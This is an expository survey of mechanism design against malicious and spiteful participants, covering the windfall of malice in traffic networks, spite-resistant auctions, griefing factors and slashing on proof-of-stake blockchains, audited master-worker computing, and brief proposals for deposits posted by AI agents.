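Babaioff and colleagues also construct a network in which malicious traffic speeds up the other drivers, an effect they call the windfall of malice. In the simplest version, two junctions, A and B, lie between the start and the finish. The roads from the start to A and from B to the finish each take $x/2$, where $x$ is the share of all traffic on that road. The roads from the start to B and from A to the finish always take 1. Two links join A to B, and each takes $x$. A connector that takes no time also lets a vehicle use both links in one trip.

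With no malicious traffic, everyone drives through A and then B, half on each link, and the trip takes 1.50. If 12% of the traffic is malicious, it takes the route that uses both links, because that route includes every road where extra traffic causes delay.

| Travel time | No malicious traffic | 12% malicious, others keep their routes | 12% malicious, others adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
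| Either link from A to B | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| B to finish | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Rational driver's trip | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.48 |

At first the malicious traffic slows the trip to 1.56, as intended. But because the links are now slower, some rational drivers, equal to 8% of all traffic, switch to the direct roads. Each of them then uses only one of the two shared roads instead of both, which frees space for everyone else. Drivers had been overusing the links because none of them considered the delay they caused others.

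This is closely related to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network slows everyone down. The price of malice here is $-1/9$, and with steeper delay curves it becomes $-d/9$, which has no lower limit. But these values give only the rate of change for the first small amount of malicious traffic. The total saving cannot exceed a third, because the trip in this network never takes less than 1.

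The windfall also depends on the malicious player being short-sighted. In Babaioff and colleagues' model, this player picks the most harmful route given the others' current routes and does not foresee that they will switch. If it sent its traffic along the ordinary routes instead, the trip would still take 1.50.

### Getting the benefit without the malice

If the benefit comes from changing what honest players do, a designer might produce it without any malicious players. Díaz, Mitsche and colleagues try to do this in *Fear in Mediation* with a mediator, a trusted adviser who privately recommends an action to each player. The players know how the mediator chooses its recommendations and follow them only if it is in their interest.

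In the inoculation game, the mediator usually recommends the efficient layout of small blocks. Occasionally it recommends a disastrous layout, in which about half the nodes are unprotected and all of those are connected. A node told to buy protection cannot tell which layout the mediator has chosen, but the instruction is evidence for the disastrous one, which has more protected nodes. In that layout, going without protection would mean about a 50% chance of infection, and this risk is enough to make the node obey.

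Díaz and colleagues prove that the resulting cost is within a constant factor of the optimum. A rough calculation for the 99-by-100 grid suggests that the mediator would need to choose the disastrous layout about one time in a hundred, giving an average total cost of around 7,000. This is less than 9,900, but the threat works only because the mediator sometimes carries it out, and each time it does, the total cost exceeds 250,000. The scheme also needs a mediator that everyone trusts, though players can sometimes replace it by exchanging messages, even when some of them are malicious.

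The same approach fails in the traffic network. Díaz and colleagues prove that if a route never gets faster as more people use it, no mediator can do better than the best Nash equilibrium. A driver who is told to take a route learns that the mediator has probably sent many others the same way, so the route is likely to be slower than usual. If the advice beat the best equilibrium, a driver could do even better by ignoring it and always taking the route with the lowest average delay. The theorem's stated condition covers only routes that do not overlap, but the conclusion also holds for the overlapping routes in the windfall network. Comparing the mediator's recommendations directly with the equilibrium traffic gives the same result whenever delays never fall as traffic increases.

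A mediator can help even in a game without a windfall. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a bar that is unpleasant when it is either empty or packed. Staying at home costs 0.5, and the best equilibrium also costs 0.5 on average. A mediator can lower the average to 1/3 by telling everyone to stay at home a third of the time and sending half of them to the bar the rest of the time. People told to stay at home obey because the bar may be empty.

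The impossibility theorem is about advice, but a designer may be able to change the network itself. If the designer closed both links between A and B, traffic would split evenly between the two direct routes and each trip would take 1.25, down from 1.48 with malicious traffic. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) concludes that a designer who chooses the network can also completely remove the extra loss from letting nodes make their own defence decisions, even if some nodes are malicious.

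### What a designer can learn from the ratio

When the price of malice is low, malicious players cannot make the worst equilibrium much worse. In *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems*, Schmid (2007) suggests using this ratio together with the price of anarchy to decide how to improve a system. If the price of anarchy is high, the designer should use incentives such as taxes. If the price of malice is high, the designer should keep malicious players out, for example by requiring a login, because they do not respond to incentives. If the price of malice is below 1, he suggests a designer could even add malicious agents.

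That last suggestion is risky, as one of Gairing's examples shows. Three players each choose between a route with two shared resources and a route with three. If all take the short route, each has a cost of 2. If all take the long route, each has a cost of 5, and this is also an equilibrium because no player gains by switching alone. Now suppose each player has a small probability $p$ of being malicious and using every resource. This makes the long route worse than the short one, so every non-malicious player takes the short route, and the expected cost in the worst equilibrium falls from 5 to $2+4p$. But if the players were already using the short route, their expected cost rises from 2 to $2+4p$, and a ratio of worst equilibria does not reflect this increase.

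Babaioff and colleagues criticize the 2006 definition of the price of malice because the two worst cases it compares may come from different systems. Schmid's later version compares the two equilibria within one system, but Gairing takes the worst case over all games separately for each half of the ratio. His price of malice therefore describes a class of games, and an engineer cannot use it to work out how much damage malicious players would do in one particular network.

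Any such ratio also assumes that the players reach an equilibrium. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) and Roughgarden (2009) show that many price of anarchy bounds still hold without one if players learn to do about as well as their best fixed action would have done. But malicious players may try to prevent any equilibrium. In Schmid's version of the inoculation game, they can keep changing whether they claim to be protected while the others respond. On some networks one malicious node can stop the system from ever settling, and two suitably placed nodes can do so on any network.

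## Auctions designed to withstand spite

In a second-price auction, a losing bidder can hurt the winner at no cost to herself because her bid sets the price he pays. The simplest remedy is to fix every price before anyone bids.

### Fixed prices in a fixed order

In a threshold mechanism, the seller puts the bidders in order and sets a price for each. The seller offers the item to the first bidder at that bidder's price and, if the bidder refuses, offers it to the next at the next bidder's price. This continues until someone accepts or no bidders remain. The bidders can also submit sealed bids, in which case a bid above the bidder's own price counts as an acceptance.

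Suppose A and B each value an item at between $0 and $10, and the seller offers it to A for $6.25, then to B for $5 if A declines. If A values the item at $8, A buys it and gains $1.75. A pays $6.25 whatever B would bid, because the seller sells the item before reaching B.

Aradhye and colleagues prove that threshold mechanisms are the only individually rational mechanisms for selling a single item in which honest bidding is always a "spite-free equilibrium". In such an equilibrium, no bidder can misreport her value to raise her own payoff, or to hurt someone else without lowering her own payoff or helping anyone. This must hold for every possible list of values, as if the bidders could see each other's bids before choosing their own. First-price auctions also fail this test. Bidders there usually bid less than their values, so a loser may find that the winning bid was below her own value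 and wish she had bid more.

In an auction that withstands spite, the winner's price cannot depend on the losers' bids. Suppose there are two bidders, A and B, and A wins whether B bids 3 or 5 but pays more when B bids 5. B pays nothing either way, because an individually rational mechanism cannot charge a loser. If B's true value is 3, B can bid 5 and raise A's price for free. To prevent this, the auction must charge A the same price for all of B's losing bids.

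With more bidders, the winner may change several times between one list of bids and another, so Aradhye and colleagues change one bidder's bid at a time and count whose payoffs change. Each step can change at most two payoffs, since only a winner can have a positive one. The bidder whose price supposedly differs sees his payoff change although his own bid never does. Everyone else starts and ends at zero, so any of their payoffs that changes must change at least twice. These counts are consistent only if some bidder's step changes another person's payoff while her own payoff never changes, which means she could harm someone else without affecting her own payoff. Similar arguments show that a loser cannot choose which of her rivals wins, which leaves a fixed order of priority.

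*Nonbossy Mechanisms* (2023) had already reached the same class of mechanisms by considering bidders with secondary goals in general. A mechanism is nonbossy if no bidder can change what others get without changing what she gets herself. The paper proves that any truthful, individually rational and nonbossy mechanism for a single item is a sequence of posted prices. It also finds that considerably more mechanisms are possible in some settings with more than one winner.

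### What fixed prices give up

Aradhye and colleagues draw two impossibility results from their theorem. The only spite-free, individually rational mechanism that is also anonymous, meaning that the bidders' names make no difference, is the one that never sells the item. The same holds if the mechanism must be efficient instead of anonymous, meaning that nobody outbids the winner. Never selling counts as efficient only because there is no winner to outbid.

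Both results follow from the fixed order. If A is offered the item first at any finite price, he will sometimes buy it when B values it more, which is inefficient. When both would accept, A wins because of his identity. The seller can avoid these situations only by setting every price at infinity.

The result on anonymity applies only to deterministic mechanisms. A seller can treat all bidders alike by offering everyone the same price in a random order. This still gives bidders no way to harm others without lowering their own payoff, because each possible order is a threshold mechanism. Randomization does not help with efficiency, however.

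The loss of efficiency shrinks as the number of bidders grows. With many independent bidders, the seller can set every price just below the highest possible value and still expect somebody to accept. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, Aradhye and colleagues calculate the prices that bring in the most revenue. Counting from the back of the line, they are

$$t_1=\tfrac12,\qquad t_{i+1}=\frac{1+t_i^2}{2},$$

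and the average revenue from $n$ bidders works out at $t_n^2$. The table converts this to values between $0 and $10 and compares it with a second-price auction in which everyone is honest.

| Bidders | Price for the first in line | Average revenue, threshold | Average revenue, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.25 | 3.91 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 6.95 | 4.83 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 8.61 | 7.41 | 8.18 |

With two bidders, the seller earns more from fixed prices than from the second-price auction in the table, because that auction has no minimum price. With three or more bidders, the seller earns less from fixed prices, and spite would widen the gap by raising bids in the second-price auction.

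Aradhye and colleagues leave open how much efficiency is lost with a given number of bidders, but the loss is easy to calculate for two. At prices of $6.25 and $5, the item goes unsold 31% of the time, and the buyers get 81% of the value they would get from a perfect allocation. A seller who cared only about efficiency would offer the item to the first bidder for $5 and, if he refused, give it to the second for free. This would raise the buyers' share of the possible value to 94% but lower expected revenue to $2.50.

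### More than one item

Fixed prices work less well against spite when there are several items, because a bidder who is indifferent between two of them can take the one that somebody else wants. Suppose two licences, X and Y, cost 5 each. The first company in line wants only one licence and values either at 5, so it gains nothing whichever it gets. The second company values X at 5 and Y at 6. If the first company reported its values truthfully, the rules would give it X, but it claims to want only Y. Its payoff is still zero, and the second company loses the gain of 1 it would have made from Y.

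A seller can avoid this by reserving a separate set of items for each bidder, or by selling everything as one bundle. Aradhye and colleagues point out that neither is likely to give the items to the bidders who value them most.

They have a better mechanism for identical items, such as equivalent blocks of spectrum, provided that each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. Each bidder in turn can buy as many of the remaining units as she likes at her own fixed price per unit. If she buys fewer than she wants, she leaves more for the others. If she buys more, she pays more for the extra units than they are worth to her, so she can't hurt the others without taking a loss herself. The condition on extra units matters even when nobody is spiteful. For example, a single block is worth nothing to a company that needs two to run a network. Under a rule that compares the value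 of each block with its price, the company won't get the first block, and it can get both only by lying.

### Guaranteeing every bidder's payoff

Bartling and Netzer's *An Externality-Robust Auction* (2014) presents an auction that, unlike fixed prices, allocates efficiently. The highest bidder wins and pays her bid, and every bidder, including the winner, receives a bonus that depends only on her own bid. The paper defines a mechanism as externality-robust if it is truthful in equilibrium and one participant's lying does not change the others' expected payoffs.

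The bonus comes from the second-price auction. Let $G(x)$ be the probability that all of a bidder's rivals have values below $x$. With $n$ bidders whose values come independently from a distribution $F$, this is $F(x)^{n-1}$. If everyone is honest, a bidder with value $v$ can expect a second-price auction to earn her

$$B(v)=\int_0^{v}G(x)\,dx .$$

Her gain is the distance from the highest rival bid up to $v$, and each point $x$ along the way counts only if all her rivals are below it. The new auction pays her this average as a certainty. If she bids $b$, her bonus is $B(b)$, and if she wins she also pays $b$. Her expected payoff is then

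$$(v-b)\,G(b)+B(b),$$

and its slope is $(v-b)\,G'(b)$. The slope is positive for bids below her value and negative for bids above it, so she does best to bid $v$ as long as her rivals are honest.

With two bidders and values spread evenly between $0 and $10, the bonus is $b^2/20$. An honest bidder who values the item at $8 receives $3.20 whether she wins or loses. In a second-price auction she would get nothing a fifth of the time and an average of $4 otherwise, for an overall average of $3.20.

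In this auction, an honest bidder who values the item at $10 gets $5, win or lose. If he wins, he pays exactly what the item is worth to him, so a spiteful rival can't reduce his profit by outbidding him. In a second-price auction, she could cut his profit from $2 to a cent by raising her bid from $8 to $9.99.

Bartling and Netzer illustrate the difference with two bidders who each value the item at either 1 or 2. If both values are equally likely, the bonus is 0 for a bid of 1 and 0.5 for a bid of 2. The table shows a bidder's average payoffs when the other bidder is honest and each is equally likely to win a tie.

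| Her strategy | Her payoff in either auction | Rival's payoff, second-price | Rival's payoff, externality-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always bid 2 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always bid 1 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the second-price auction she can give up 0.125 to cost him 0.25, which is worthwhile if her spite weight is above one half. In the externality-robust auction the same overbid costs her just as much but has no effect on him. The last row matters for companies that own shares in their competitors, because they have a reason to bid low in a second-price auction. The externality-robust auction removes that reason too.

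The seller's average revenue also stays the same when one bidder bids dishonestly. A bidder who bids too high pays more but collects a larger bonus, and the seller loses payments from the rivals she displaces. On average, these changes cancel out. So if a false bid sends the item to the wrong person, the false bidder's own payoff falls by the value wasted.

Riley and Samuelson had already described these rules in 1981 as the "Santa Claus auction", but Bartling and Netzer point out that the 1981 paper did not cover how the auction deals with externalities.

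### The Zurich experiment

Bartling and Netzer tested the auction on students in Zurich in 2013. Participants bid in pairs for 24 rounds, with a new partner and a new value between 1 and 100 in each round. Seventy people played a second-price auction, and another seventy played the externality-robust auction with a sheet listing the bonus for each bid. Another 132 played one of the two auctions against a computer that replayed bids from the human sessions. They faced the same values and opposing bids as their counterparts in those sessions, but their bids could not reduce another person's earnings.

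| Auction | Average bid minus value, human rival | Average bid minus value, computer |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Externality-robust | −0.4 | 0.1 |

In the second-price auction, bidders overbid by about 10% of the average value against people and 4% against the computer. This difference is good evidence that much of the overbidding against people was spite, though the remaining 4% must have another cause. In the externality-robust auction, bidders did not overbid on average, and whether the rival was human made no difference.

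Enjoyment of winning does not explain these differences, because it should have raised bids in all four versions. Bartling and Netzer measured this enjoyment by letting participants spend up to 20 points trying to win a contest with no prize. Those who spent more also tended to bid more in the auctions, but the relationship was statistically clear only when they bid against the computer.

In the second-price auction against people, bidders overbid by about 1.7 points less for each additional puzzle they solved on a twelve-puzzle test. There was no such pattern in the other versions. Bartling and Netzer suggest that people who score well may be less spiteful, citing studies that link such scores to cooperation. They also cite studies that found no link or the opposite one, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

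Although the average error was zero, individual bids were more scattered in the externality-robust auction than in the second-price auction. People tended to bid too much when their values were low and too little when they were high. As a result, the new auction was hardly more efficient, with the item going to the person with the higher value in 90.1% of cases, compared with 89.3% in the second-price auction. Average revenue was 34.0 points, compared with 38.0 in the second-price auction. Honest bidding would have produced about 33.8 in either, so overbidding earned the seller about 4 points per sale in the second-price auction.

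### What the guarantee costs

In the externality-robust auction, bidding honestly is the best strategy only on average and only while the others are honest. Suppose the bidder who values the item at $8 learns that her rival has bid $10. If she bids honestly, she loses and collects a bonus of $3.20, but if she bids $9.99, she still loses and collects $4.99. She doesn't have to be spiteful to do this, and the seller pays for it. If she learns instead that he has bid $1, she can bid just over $1 and gain about $7.

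The seller also has to know how the bidders' values are distributed, because the bonus depends on it. Suppose the seller believes values run up to $20 when they stop at $10. The bonus for each bid is then half what it should be, and two self-interested bidders will bid about 59% of their values in equilibrium. The winner now profits from the item itself, and a spiteful rival can take that profit away by outbidding him.

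The bonuses can exceed the price when high values are rare, because the seller then has to offer large bonuses to stop high-value bidders from bidding low. This cannot happen when values are evenly spread. For example, if each of two bidders has a value of 1 with probability 90%, and of 2 or 3 with probability 5% each, the bonus for a bid of 3 is 1.85. If both bid 3, the seller collects 3 and pays out 3.70. Honest bidders would both bid 3 in only one of every 400 auctions on average, but two bidders acting together could do so every time.

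In the published version, *An externality-robust auction* (2016), Bartling and Netzer describe a trade-off between protecting against spite and making honest bidding a dominant strategy. The two auctions were about equally efficient in the laboratory, so Bartling and Netzer suggest that the two properties are equally important. This may not hold in other settings, because the balance depends on how spiteful the bidders are and how well they understand a table of bonuses.

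### Testing bidders at random

Fiat and colleagues' mechanism, rVCG, first collects a bid from each of the $n$ participants. It usually runs the VCG mechanism on these bids, but with a small probability $\delta$ it instead picks one participant at random and gives only that participant a test in which lying costs money.

One way to run the test is to draw a random price from the range of possible values and sell to the participant if her bid is at least that high. An honest participant then buys exactly when the price is no higher than her value. If values range from $0 to $10, bidding $1 above her value costs a participant 5 cents per test on average, the same as against one honest rival in a second-price auction, and bidding $2 above it costs 20 cents. Nobody else takes part in the test, so lying can't hurt a rival.

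Fiat and colleagues call a mechanism $c$-strongly truthful if lying costs at least an amount that grows with the square of the lie. Let $u_v(b)$ be the payoff of a participant with value $v$ who bids $b$. The condition is

$$u_v(v)-u_v(b)\;\ge\;\frac{c}{2}\,(b-v)^2 .$$

Ordinary dominant-strategy truthfulness is the case $c=0$, where a lie need not lower the liar's payoff. For values between $L$ and $H$, the random-price test achieves $c=1/(H-L)$, and Fiat and colleagues prove that no mechanism for a single participant and a single item can achieve a larger $c$. If values have no upper limit, no positive $c$ is possible.

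The square is what makes the test work. Under VCG, the pleasure a spiteful participant gets from a lie grows at most in proportion to its size, whereas the expected penalty grows with its square. A large enough lie is therefore never worthwhile, although a small one may be. With values scaled to run from 0 to 1 and a spite weight of at most $\gamma$, honesty beats any bid further from the truth than

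$$\frac{4(1-\delta)\,n^2\gamma}{\delta},$$

whatever the others do. Fiat and colleagues do not predict which of the remaining bids people will choose. They assume only that nobody makes a bid that honesty would always beat, so the seller does not need to know how values are distributed.

The main theorem limits the damage that these smaller lies can do. If

$$\gamma<\frac{\epsilon\,\delta}{8(1-\delta)^2n^3},$$

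then each participant's payoff, leaving spite aside, is at least $(1-\delta)$ times what she would have earned under VCG with everyone honest, minus $\epsilon$.

Suppose there are ten bidders, the mechanism runs a test one time in ten, and the permitted loss $\epsilon$ is 0.01. On a scale of $0 to $10 this is 10 cents, which is reasonable given that the winner of an honest second-price auction with ten evenly distributed values gains 91 cents on average. The bound is then

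$$\gamma<\frac{0.01\times 0.1}{8\times 0.81\times 1000}\approx 0.00000015 .$$

At that weight, a bidder would pay at most 15 cents to make a rival lose a million dollars. Fiat and colleagues introduce the mechanism with the example of a bidder who would pay 5 cents to make someone else lose a dollar. To withstand that bidder's spite under the same conditions, the seller would have to run the test instead of an actual auction 99.5% of the time.

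Fiat and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted spite is very small, and Chen and Micali (2016) make the same criticism in *Auction Revenue in the General Spiteful-Utility Model*. The theorem may be too pessimistic, because its proof allows for a lie that hurts all nine rivals at once, while in a single-item auction only the winner can overpay. Fiat and colleagues leave open whether another mechanism could tolerate much more spite.

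The Zurich results also suggest that people may not behave as the theorem assumes, avoiding any bid that an honest bid would always beat, however small the difference. Bidding against the computer in Zurich was almost the same task as this test, and people still overbid by 4%. An overbid of 2 points out of 100 lowers the bidder's payoff by only about 0.02 points on average.

### Sellers who profit from spite

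A seller who knows how spiteful the bidders are may prefer to exploit that spite. Tang and Sandholm derive a revenue-maximising auction by adapting Myerson's 1981 design. Myerson's auction adjusts each bidder's value for what the seller can hope to extract, then sells to the bidder with the highest adjusted value. Tang and Sandholm include spite in the adjustment and require bidders to pay even when the seller keeps the item.

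Chen and Micali show that a seller who knows a bidder is spiteful can use that spite to extract money from him. Suppose the seller knows that bidder 1 would give up at least 10 cents to cost bidder 2 a dollar. The seller asks bidder 1 for $101 and threatens to give bidder 2 $1,020 if he refuses. For bidder 1, that would be at least as bad as losing $102, so he pays. The seller gives bidder 2 50 cents for taking part and keeps the item. The same scheme can raise any amount, provided that bidder 1 believes the seller would carry out the threat and has the money to pay.

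The scheme also shows why individual rationality is harder to define for spiteful participants. Bidder 1 could refuse without losing money, but he pays because refusing would make a rival rich.

### A bidder who will pay any price

Aradhye and colleagues consider only harm that costs the bidder nothing, because they argue that shareholders rarely accept a loss just to inflict a larger one on a competitor. This may be right for most companies, but some of Kirchkamp and Mill's participants paid to hurt someone else.

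Threshold mechanisms give spiteful bidders some opportunity to harm others. Suppose the seller offers an item first to A for $6.25 and then to B for $5, and A values it at $6. Buying it would cost A 25 cents and deprive B of an average gain of $1.25, so he will buy it if his spite weight is above 0.2. If A is malicious, he will buy the item however little he values it. B can't harm A this way, because A has already bought or refused by the time the seller turns to her. A seller who suspects one bidder can therefore protect all the others by putting that bidder last.

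The externality-robust auction works for spite of any strength. An honest bidder receives $B(v)$ whether she wins or loses, so malicious rivals cannot change that amount, however many there are and whatever they bid. But a malicious bidder with no use for the item can still bid $10, collect the $5 bonus and waste the item, at a net cost of $5. Bartling and Netzer note that their auction does not help when bidders care about who wins, as they would if one of the buyers were dangerous.

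The seller also loses out if the other bidder expects a bid of $10, because she will bid $9.99 to get the bonus and the seller will be left with one cent.

The table shows how each design performs against one bidder who will pay any price to do harm.

| Design | Is honesty still best for self-interested bidders? | Do honest bidders keep their payoffs? | Does the item go to the right bidder? |
|---|---|---|---|
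| Threshold mechanism | Yes | Only those ahead of the malicious bidder | Not reliably, even without malice |
| Externality-robust auction | No | Yes | No |
| rVCG | Yes | No | No |

rVCG does little more than plain VCG to deter this bidder. If there are ten bidders and the mechanism runs a test one time in ten, it tests her only 1% of the time. If she has no use for the item and bids $10, a test costs her $5 on average, which is 5 cents per round. A fixed test price of $9.99 instead of a random one would raise that to only about 10 cents, and the test would no longer penalize lies that stay below $9.99. To make her bid expensive, the seller would have to test more often, and so hold fewer auctions, or find a penalty outside the auction.

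## Payments, deposits and audits that make harm expensive

The VCG mechanism charges a participant who changes the outcome exactly the value the others lose as a result, according to their reports. But a participant who only raises someone else's payment is not charged for that harm, because the payment formula includes the others' values for the outcome but not their payments.

### What harm costs under VCG

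Suppose A values an item at 10 and B values it at 8, and both bid honestly. M is malicious and values it at 0.

| M's bid | Winner | A's gain | Seller receives | M pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 9 | A | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 11 | M | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If M bids 9, A loses half its gain and M pays nothing. If M bids 11, M wins and pays 10, the full value A reported. A is only 2 worse off, since it would have paid the seller 8 anyway. VCG therefore charges M heavily for diverting the item to the wrong bidder but nothing for making the right bidder overpay.

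The high price also depends on each participant using one name. Brown University's lecture notes *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism* (2025) point out that bidders can collude with themselves by bidding under false names. In the server example, department C could get storage bought by reporting 60, but had to pay 50. If C could register twice and report 60 each time, it would pay nothing, because storage would still win if either report were removed. Two malicious departments could do the same. The trick fails in a single-item auction. If M bids 11 and 12 under two names, M wins and pays 11.

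### Damage per dollar

A blockchain is a ledger that many independently owned computers keep in agreement, and its designers must expect some owners to be hostile. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) rates attacks by their griefing factor, the damage an attacker does to others for each dollar it loses. When M bids 11, A loses 2 and M loses 10, so the factor is 0.2. The bid of 9 costs M nothing, so its factor is infinite.

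A designer can calculate the griefing factor from the payoffs inside the mechanism, without knowing what an attacker might gain elsewhere. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* states that the factor gives security only if the attacker's outside rewards have an upper limit. A limit on the attacker's money also limits the damage. At a factor of 3, an attacker with $1,000 to lose can do at most $3,000 of damage. A spiteful participant who puts a weight of $-0.5$ on others' payoffs will attack only if the factor is above 2.

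Buterin shows how a payment rule can lower the factor. Validators, the computers that vote on what goes into the ledger, earn a reward for each recorded vote. In his simplified model, an attacker who controls half of them can keep other validators' votes out. If each recorded vote earns a fixed $1, this costs the attacker nothing. Buterin's alternative lowers the reward for every recorded vote when others are missing. If 90% of the votes are recorded, each one earns 90 cents. Suppose an attacker with 500 of 1,000 validators suppresses 100 of the others' votes. The attacker loses $50, the victims lose $100, and the other 400 honest validators lose $40. The factor is $140/50=2.8$. It is close to 3 for very small attacks and falls to 2 if the attacker suppresses all 500 honest votes.

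A drawback of the new rule is that a validator that stays silent now lowers everyone else's pay as well as its own, at a factor (their loss divided by its loss) of up to 1. Under the fixed reward, it hurt only itself. The penalty falls on everyone because the protocol cannot determine whether a validator kept silent or others suppressed its vote. If a missing message costs the sender $3 and the recipient $1, the recipient can hurt the sender at a factor of 3, and the sender can hurt the recipient at a factor of one third. The two factors are always reciprocals, so at least one of them is 1 or more.

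Victims may also leave, and this can make an attack profitable. In a discouragement attack, the attacker lowers other validators' earnings until some of them quit and the rest share the rewards. Buterin calculates that if the total reward is fixed and the number of willing validators rises in proportion to what each can earn, each remaining validator, including the attacker's, regains half of what each victim initially lost. For example, at a factor of 3, an attacker with half the validators might lose 2 cents per validator while each victim loses 6. Each remaining validator then regains 3 cents, leaving the attacker 1 cent ahead per validator. If each validator's reward were instead inversely proportional to the square root of the number of validators, each would regain 2 cents and the attacker would break even.

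An attacker who drives everyone else out can take over the ledger cheaply. Buterin suggests slowing departures, freezing withdrawals during an attack, and letting newcomers pledge to join if enough others do. He considers none of these perfect.

### Deposits that an attacker can lose

A participant who has posted a deposit can lose more than one who can only be denied a reward. On a proof-of-stake blockchain, validators lock up coins before they can vote, and the protocol confiscates the coins of a validator that provably breaks the rules, which is called slashing. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) compares slashing to the mix of rewards and penalties that firms use to motivate employees.

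Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, ask when slashing can work. They consider an attack that makes honest participants accept two conflicting versions of the ledger, so the attacker can spend the same money twice. Bitcoin's creator had argued that such an attack would destroy the value of the attacker's own coins, but it would destroy the value of everyone else's too. Budish and colleagues require a penalty that falls only on the attacker. If the coin's price stays the same, honest participants must always be able to recover their deposits, and the attacker must lose part of its own.

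This requires proof of guilt, such as one validator's signature on two conflicting votes. The proof must reach honest participants before the attacker withdraws its deposit, and they must then agree on who has lost what. Whether they can do all this depends on the network:

- If honest participants may go offline unpredictably, an attacker with half the resources can escape a targeted penalty. It builds a second ledger in private and publishes it later, and newcomers cannot tell which side was hiding.
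- If messages can take arbitrarily long, one third is enough. The attacker shows different ledgers to two honest groups and sells its stake before they compare notes.
- If honest validators stay online and delays have a known limit, slashing can punish any successful attacker with less than two thirds of the stake.

The need to catch an attacker before it cashes out explains why Ethereum makes validators wait a long time to withdraw their deposits.

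Suppose validators have deposited $90 million and an attacker owns 40% of it, or $36 million. In the third case, Budish and colleagues' protocol confiscates at least a third of all deposits, so the attacker keeps at most

$$\frac{0.4-\tfrac13}{0.4}=\frac16$$

of its stake. It loses $30 million and keeps $6 million. If the attack takes $12 million from its victims, the griefing factor is 0.4 and the attacker is $18 million worse off. If it takes $60 million, the factor is 2 and the attack pays. Without slashing, the attacker's only cost might be tying up its money. At an interest rate of 5% a year, holding $36 million for a day costs about $4,900.

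Unlike a fine that leaves voting power unchanged, slashing is also useful against an attacker who doesn't care about money, because the attacker loses votes along with its deposit. In this example, its share falls from 40% of the stake to 10% of what remains, which is too little to repeat the attack.

Slashing is much less suited to punishing participants that stop responding. Budish and colleagues focus on conflicting ledgers partly because only a rule-breaker can cause them, whereas a slow network can also make a ledger stall. Ethereum does penalise validators that appear inactive, but an honest validator that loses its connection can be penalised too.

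### Auditing workers of unknown type

When misconduct leaves no signed evidence, someone has to check the work. In *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Internet-based Master-Worker Computing with Untrusted and Selfish Workers*, Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro study a master computer that sends the same task to an odd number $n$ of workers. Each worker is malicious with probability $p_\mu$, rational with probability $p_\rho$, and otherwise altruistic. Malicious workers always return a wrong answer, altruistic workers always return the right one, and rational workers do whatever pays better. The master knows these probabilities but not the type of any particular worker.

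After collecting the answers, the master audits with probability $p_A$, which means doing the task itself. It then pays the honest workers and fines the cheats. If it doesn't audit, it accepts the majority answer. Fernández Anta and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all cheats return the same wrong answer, so the chance of accepting a wrong result is

$$P_{\text{wrong}}=(1-p_A)\sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{i}q^i(1-q)^{n-i}.$$

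Here $q$ is the chance that a given worker cheats. It equals $p_\mu$ if rational workers are honest and $p_\mu+p_\rho$ if they all cheat.

What a rational worker does depends on the payments. Let $c$ be the cost of computing the answer, $w$ the pay and $F$ the fine, and suppose the master pays everyone when it does not audit. Cheating saves $c$ but loses $w+F$ whenever an audit takes place. Honesty is therefore better if

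$$p_A>\frac{c}{w+F}.$$

With a cost of $1, pay of $4 and a fine of $16, an audit rate just above 5% is enough. The table applies this to nine workers and a master that tolerates a 1% chance of error.

| Malicious / rational / altruistic | Chance of a wrong majority if rational workers are honest | The same if they cheat | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% / 90% | 0.003% | 0.09% | none |
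| 10% / 60% / 30% | 0.09% | 90% | just over 5% |
| 25% / 45% / 30% | 4.9% | 90% | 80% |

Fines help most in the middle row, where the master would have to audit 98.9% of tasks if rational workers ignored them. In the bottom row, malicious workers alone produce too many wrong majorities, and fines do not change their behavior. Fernández Anta and colleagues' algorithm then assumes that every rational worker cheats, and audits 98.9% of tasks. That is more than necessary with these payments, because rational workers are still honest when the master audits 80%. Either rate removes most of the benefit of hiring workers.

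The fines don't make cheating unprofitable for a malicious worker. At an audit rate of 6%, an honest worker earns $3 per task after costs, and a cheat earns an average of $2.80. If the master paid only after an audit, a cheat would lose money on average, but so would an honest worker unless the master audited more than a quarter of the tasks. Cheating is easier to deter in volunteer projects such as SETI@home, where Fernández Anta and colleagues assume that computing costs volunteers nothing and that they value public recognition. Under those assumptions, even the smallest chance of an audit makes honesty worthwhile for rational volunteers.

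The master also has to know the mix of workers. A later design, *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing* (2013), drops this requirement and instead builds a reputation for each worker over many rounds. It still assumes that malicious workers always cheat. A worker that behaved well until an important task would be harder to catch.

Without an audit, penalties can fall on honest participants. Fernández Anta and colleagues consider one payment rule that fines whoever is in the minority, so if five of the nine workers cheat, the four honest ones are fined. Honest mistakes cause a similar problem in *TRUST* (2025), a proposal for checking the reasoning of language models. Human checkers earn a reward for each correct vote and may lose part of a deposit for an incorrect one. Suppose the reward is $1, the fine is $10, and half of all incorrect votes lead to a fine. A checker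 who is wrong 10% of the time earns 40 cents per vote on average, but one who is wrong 20% of the time loses 20 cents and would do better not to take part.

### What an AI agent could forfeit

Several proposals would apply deposits to AI agents that trade or work for others. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) lists possible deposits: computing resources such as processor hours, the agent's public record, and payment held by a third party until the work is verified. *The Agent Economy* (2026) considers cryptocurrency put up by the agent, compulsory insurance, and liability for whoever sponsors the agent. It recommends relying on sponsors' liability at first and moving gradually to the other two.

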